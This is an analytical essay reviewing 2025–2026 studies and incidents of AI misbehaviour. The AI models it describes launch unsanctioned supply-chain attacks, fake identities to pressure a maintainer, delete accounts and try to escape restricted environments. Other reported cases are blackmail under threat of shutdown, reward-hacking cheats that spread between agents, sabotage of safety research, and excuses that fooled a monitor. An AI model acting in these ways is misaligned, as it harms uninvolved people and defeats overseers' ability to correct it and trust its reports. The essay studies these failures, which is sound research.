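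In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that check new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, copied its users' data and deleted an account. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Such conduct therefore seems rare, although only 9.2 million of the transcripts had enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

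In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 122 runs across all the models.

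AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, which is why the programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Cyber Daily reports that the tasks had no apparent solution, and that the testers hadn't thought they needed to forbid the models to manipulate people. These conditions explain how the attacks were possible but don't make them acceptable. If a human security expert couldn't finish an exercise, most clients would expect to be told, and would be appalled if the expert attacked a stranger instead.

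Both organisations then simulated these situations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios to measure how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful act, including deceiving a person or faking an identity. It also tested whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary software work.

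| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Any severely harmful act | Tried to break out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

The rates in the middle column are higher partly because the AI system that ran those simulations tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on every measure. Another newer model, Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs.

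In simulations, newer OpenAI models carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports rates of 0% for GPT-5.5, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, which was tested before its release. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on a real network.

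The models also gave different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This makes GPT-5.5's clean record less reassuring, because a more capable model that reasoned the same way might have overcome those obstacles.

### Protecting or enriching itself

The best-known evidence of self-protection is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

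When the researchers varied the circumstances, they found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal was enough to make models misbehave. Models almost never misbehaved when neither was present. Some resorted to blackmail even after reading that their replacement would pursue the same goal. That looks like self-protection for its own sake, since the goal didn't require it.

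However, the researchers had deliberately closed off the milder options and put emails about the affair and the shutdown in the same inbox. This setup resembles the plot of a thriller, and language models are trained on many thrillers, so they may have been following a familiar story. Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, released in October 2025, no longer blackmail anyone in this test. But the scenario is now famous, and newer models may recognise it.

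The 2026 incidents show much less sign of self-interest. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence. Mythos 5 did look for cryptocurrency, but it needed the money to pay for a phone number that would help it complete the task. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour in 2007, in which an AI seeks money as a means to another goal.

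Some of the models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, failed because of another configuration error, and tried seven more times. During the same run, it also broke into a stranger's machine. In another case, a research model that Anthropic used internally attacked outside systems after its target shut down. When researchers replayed that case and added a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding the target gone. An agent determined to keep itself running, or to win by any means, would be unlikely to behave this way.

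In one real case that looks more like spite, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code. Anthropic cites the case in a 2026 follow-up that tested models from six developers, and describes it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. A person might do the same out of wounded pride, but the agent may only have been pursuing its assignment to get code accepted, and we can't tell which from a single case.

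### When a model learns that people will get hurt

Long-running models work partly from a written summary of what they have done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July incident and cut it off just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

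With more edits, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But with the full set of edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the edits also included a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would do real harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. Still, only 11–57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

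This resembles the behavior of the more psychopathic prisoners in Lindsay Drayton's experiment, who tended to take another person's perspective only when they had to.

Anthropic's replays of its own Mythos 5 incident suggest a less sinister explanation, that the model's recent actions outweighed everything else in determining what it did next. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Hints that the internet was real greatly changed what the model wrote but barely changed what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, they raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from 11% to 88%, but it went out of bounds in about 45% of replays with or without the hints.

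A line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route, but the model still looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of replays. The difference in timing may explain why AISI's edits had so little effect, since they were buried in a summary of past work.

Opus 4.7 already believed that its target was real, but it treated the attack as authorised. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when a record was added showing that the company was a long-established business. A notice that forbade access cut the rate to 23%, and a firm message from the operator cut it to zero. The model responded to rules about permission and not to the existence of victims. Restraint that depends on permission would protect nobody if the operator were an enhanced tyrant who wanted the attack.

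Mythos 5 mostly dismissed concern for the victims by writing that they were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the bad arguments they catalogued all supported continuing. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers keep such files.

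During a replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. An agent that 20 times took a 5% risk of attacking a stranger would, on average, attack one.

### Recklessness learned in training

Anthropic concludes that its models were reckless. They kept trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm, and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. The history of Mythos 5 supports this reading. Anthropic trained one version on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. A second version skipped most of this training. The company released the second because employees found it much more usable, although it scored slightly worse on tests of good conduct.

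Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers took a model from midway through training and continued training it with more tasks of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. As Boudry and Friederich would point out, people did all the selecting here. But they chose the version that seemed more productive and got some aggression with it, as the egg farmers did when they bred from the hens that laid the most.

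Training on simulated tasks may also teach bad habits. During training, Mythos 5 sometimes did something dishonest or risky on a mock website and justified it by noting that the site wasn't real. In one example, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Such acts were rare, and fell from about 0.65% of attempts at certain computer tasks early in training to 0.14% later. The model also assumed that websites were fake when it was on the real internet.

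In Anthropic's data, the average score for biased reasoning in Opus 5 fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 near the end. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning is what makes an agent ruthless, so he might have expected it to rise. What the training rewards seems to matter more than the amount of training. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating, and that version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the same test did.

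### Imitation of human characters

Some AI misbehavior goes beyond recklessness. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of the time, the model recommended something harmful or said, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

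In a comparison group, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it to teach a class on security, and the model stayed well behaved. This suggests that the misbehaving model had learned what kind of character would secretly give people dangerous code, and then played that character everywhere. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside such a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore the original character.

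Cheating can have the same effect. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic study of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it started cheating, its misconduct increased on every test, and it began to sabotage safety research. The researchers largely prevented this other misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, although it continued to cheat.

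All this fits Drexler's view that models pick up human motives from text. It also complicates Byrnes's view that imitating mostly decent people keeps language models decent, because a small amount of training can change which people a model imitates.

Models also imitate each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Agents built on an OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, 94% of those that saw it cheated too.

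An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record still went on to cheat. Warnings from honest colleagues worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations, that an accepted cheat gives other agents permission to cheat or that it shows them how. Permission must be at least part of the explanation, because 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, even though they had no cheat to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

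The agents in these experiments gained nothing for themselves, and they behaved more like new employees who pick up bad habits from coworkers than like psychopaths, who don't need a colleague's approval. The habit was also fairly shallow. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, but when a new agent took over with only written notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. A company running thousands of agents in one shared workspace would still have reason to worry.

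### Is any of it really deception?

Boudry denies that a language model can deceive anyone in the full sense. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings has no idea that it is fooling a bird, but the genes for those patterns spread if the bird leaves it alone. A language model's future does not depend on whether it fools its users, at least once a company has deployed it. He thinks its lies, like a chatbot's declarations of love, only look like the real thing.

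This is a good reason not to infer a hidden self from a false statement, but it is less convincing when applied to the process that produces models. Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 that its employees preferred, and a model that pleased its testers by misleading them might be chosen the same way. Boudry could answer that the model would still have no lasting interest in whether it was chosen.

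He concedes that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough". One of his readers argues that an AI can act against people without malice if it is very good at whatever its code rewards. The reader cites an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Another reader objects that agents will soon have coherent goals over long periods, even if chatbots did not. The runs in Anthropic's incidents already lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

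Mythos 5 tried to mislead a software maintainer using invented people, and the maintainer would have suffered the same harm whether or not the model had interests of its own. Whether a model has such interests matters more for preventing harm. Giving the research model an honourable way to quit removed most of its reason to attack anyone. The same offer would do little to restrain a system that wanted to survive or gain power, because quitting would prevent it from doing either.

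On present evidence, recklessness best explains the hacking incidents. Imitation better explains the sudden change of character in Betley's models, and perhaps the blackmail. There is little sign of a lasting drive for power or survival, although a system that hid such a drive well might look much the same.

### From present models to superintelligence

Better test results don't necessarily mean better character, because newer models more often identify a situation as a possible test. In the simulated attacks, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the better-behaved Claude models that followed raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. In the 2025 blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where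 it wrote that the situation was a test.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, models did serious harm only after stating that the surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. A simulation may therefore overstate or understate how badly a model would treat real people, depending on what the model infers the simulation is for. Researchers who study human generosity have a similar problem, but they can hand in a lost wallet without making the receptionist suspicious. An equivalent test is much harder to arrange for an AI system that examines every detail of its environment.

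A perfect score doesn't rule out rare failures. If Opus 5.5 would try to deliver malicious code in 1% of situations like AISI's, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 300 runs.

Greater ability alone evidently doesn't make an AI system ruthless or considerate. UK AISI found in one analysis that every model sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises, but more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than others. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison and behaved far better than Mythos 5, whereas OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. Training appears to have a large influence on how ruthless or considerate a system is.

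It is much less certain that this influence would last in a superintelligence. People discovered what Mythos 5 had done largely by reading its written reasoning, which can already mislead. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that looks for dangerous conduct in such records. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the claim that everything was simulated persuaded it too. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A superintelligence could presumably invent much better excuses, and human supervisors might also accept them.

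Byrnes would add that we can learn little from language models about a superintelligence built another way. If it does develop from language models, their present weaknesses could become far more dangerous as the models grow more capable, even without becoming more common. In one simulated run, for example, Mythos 5 gave up on an attack because it couldn't open an email account.
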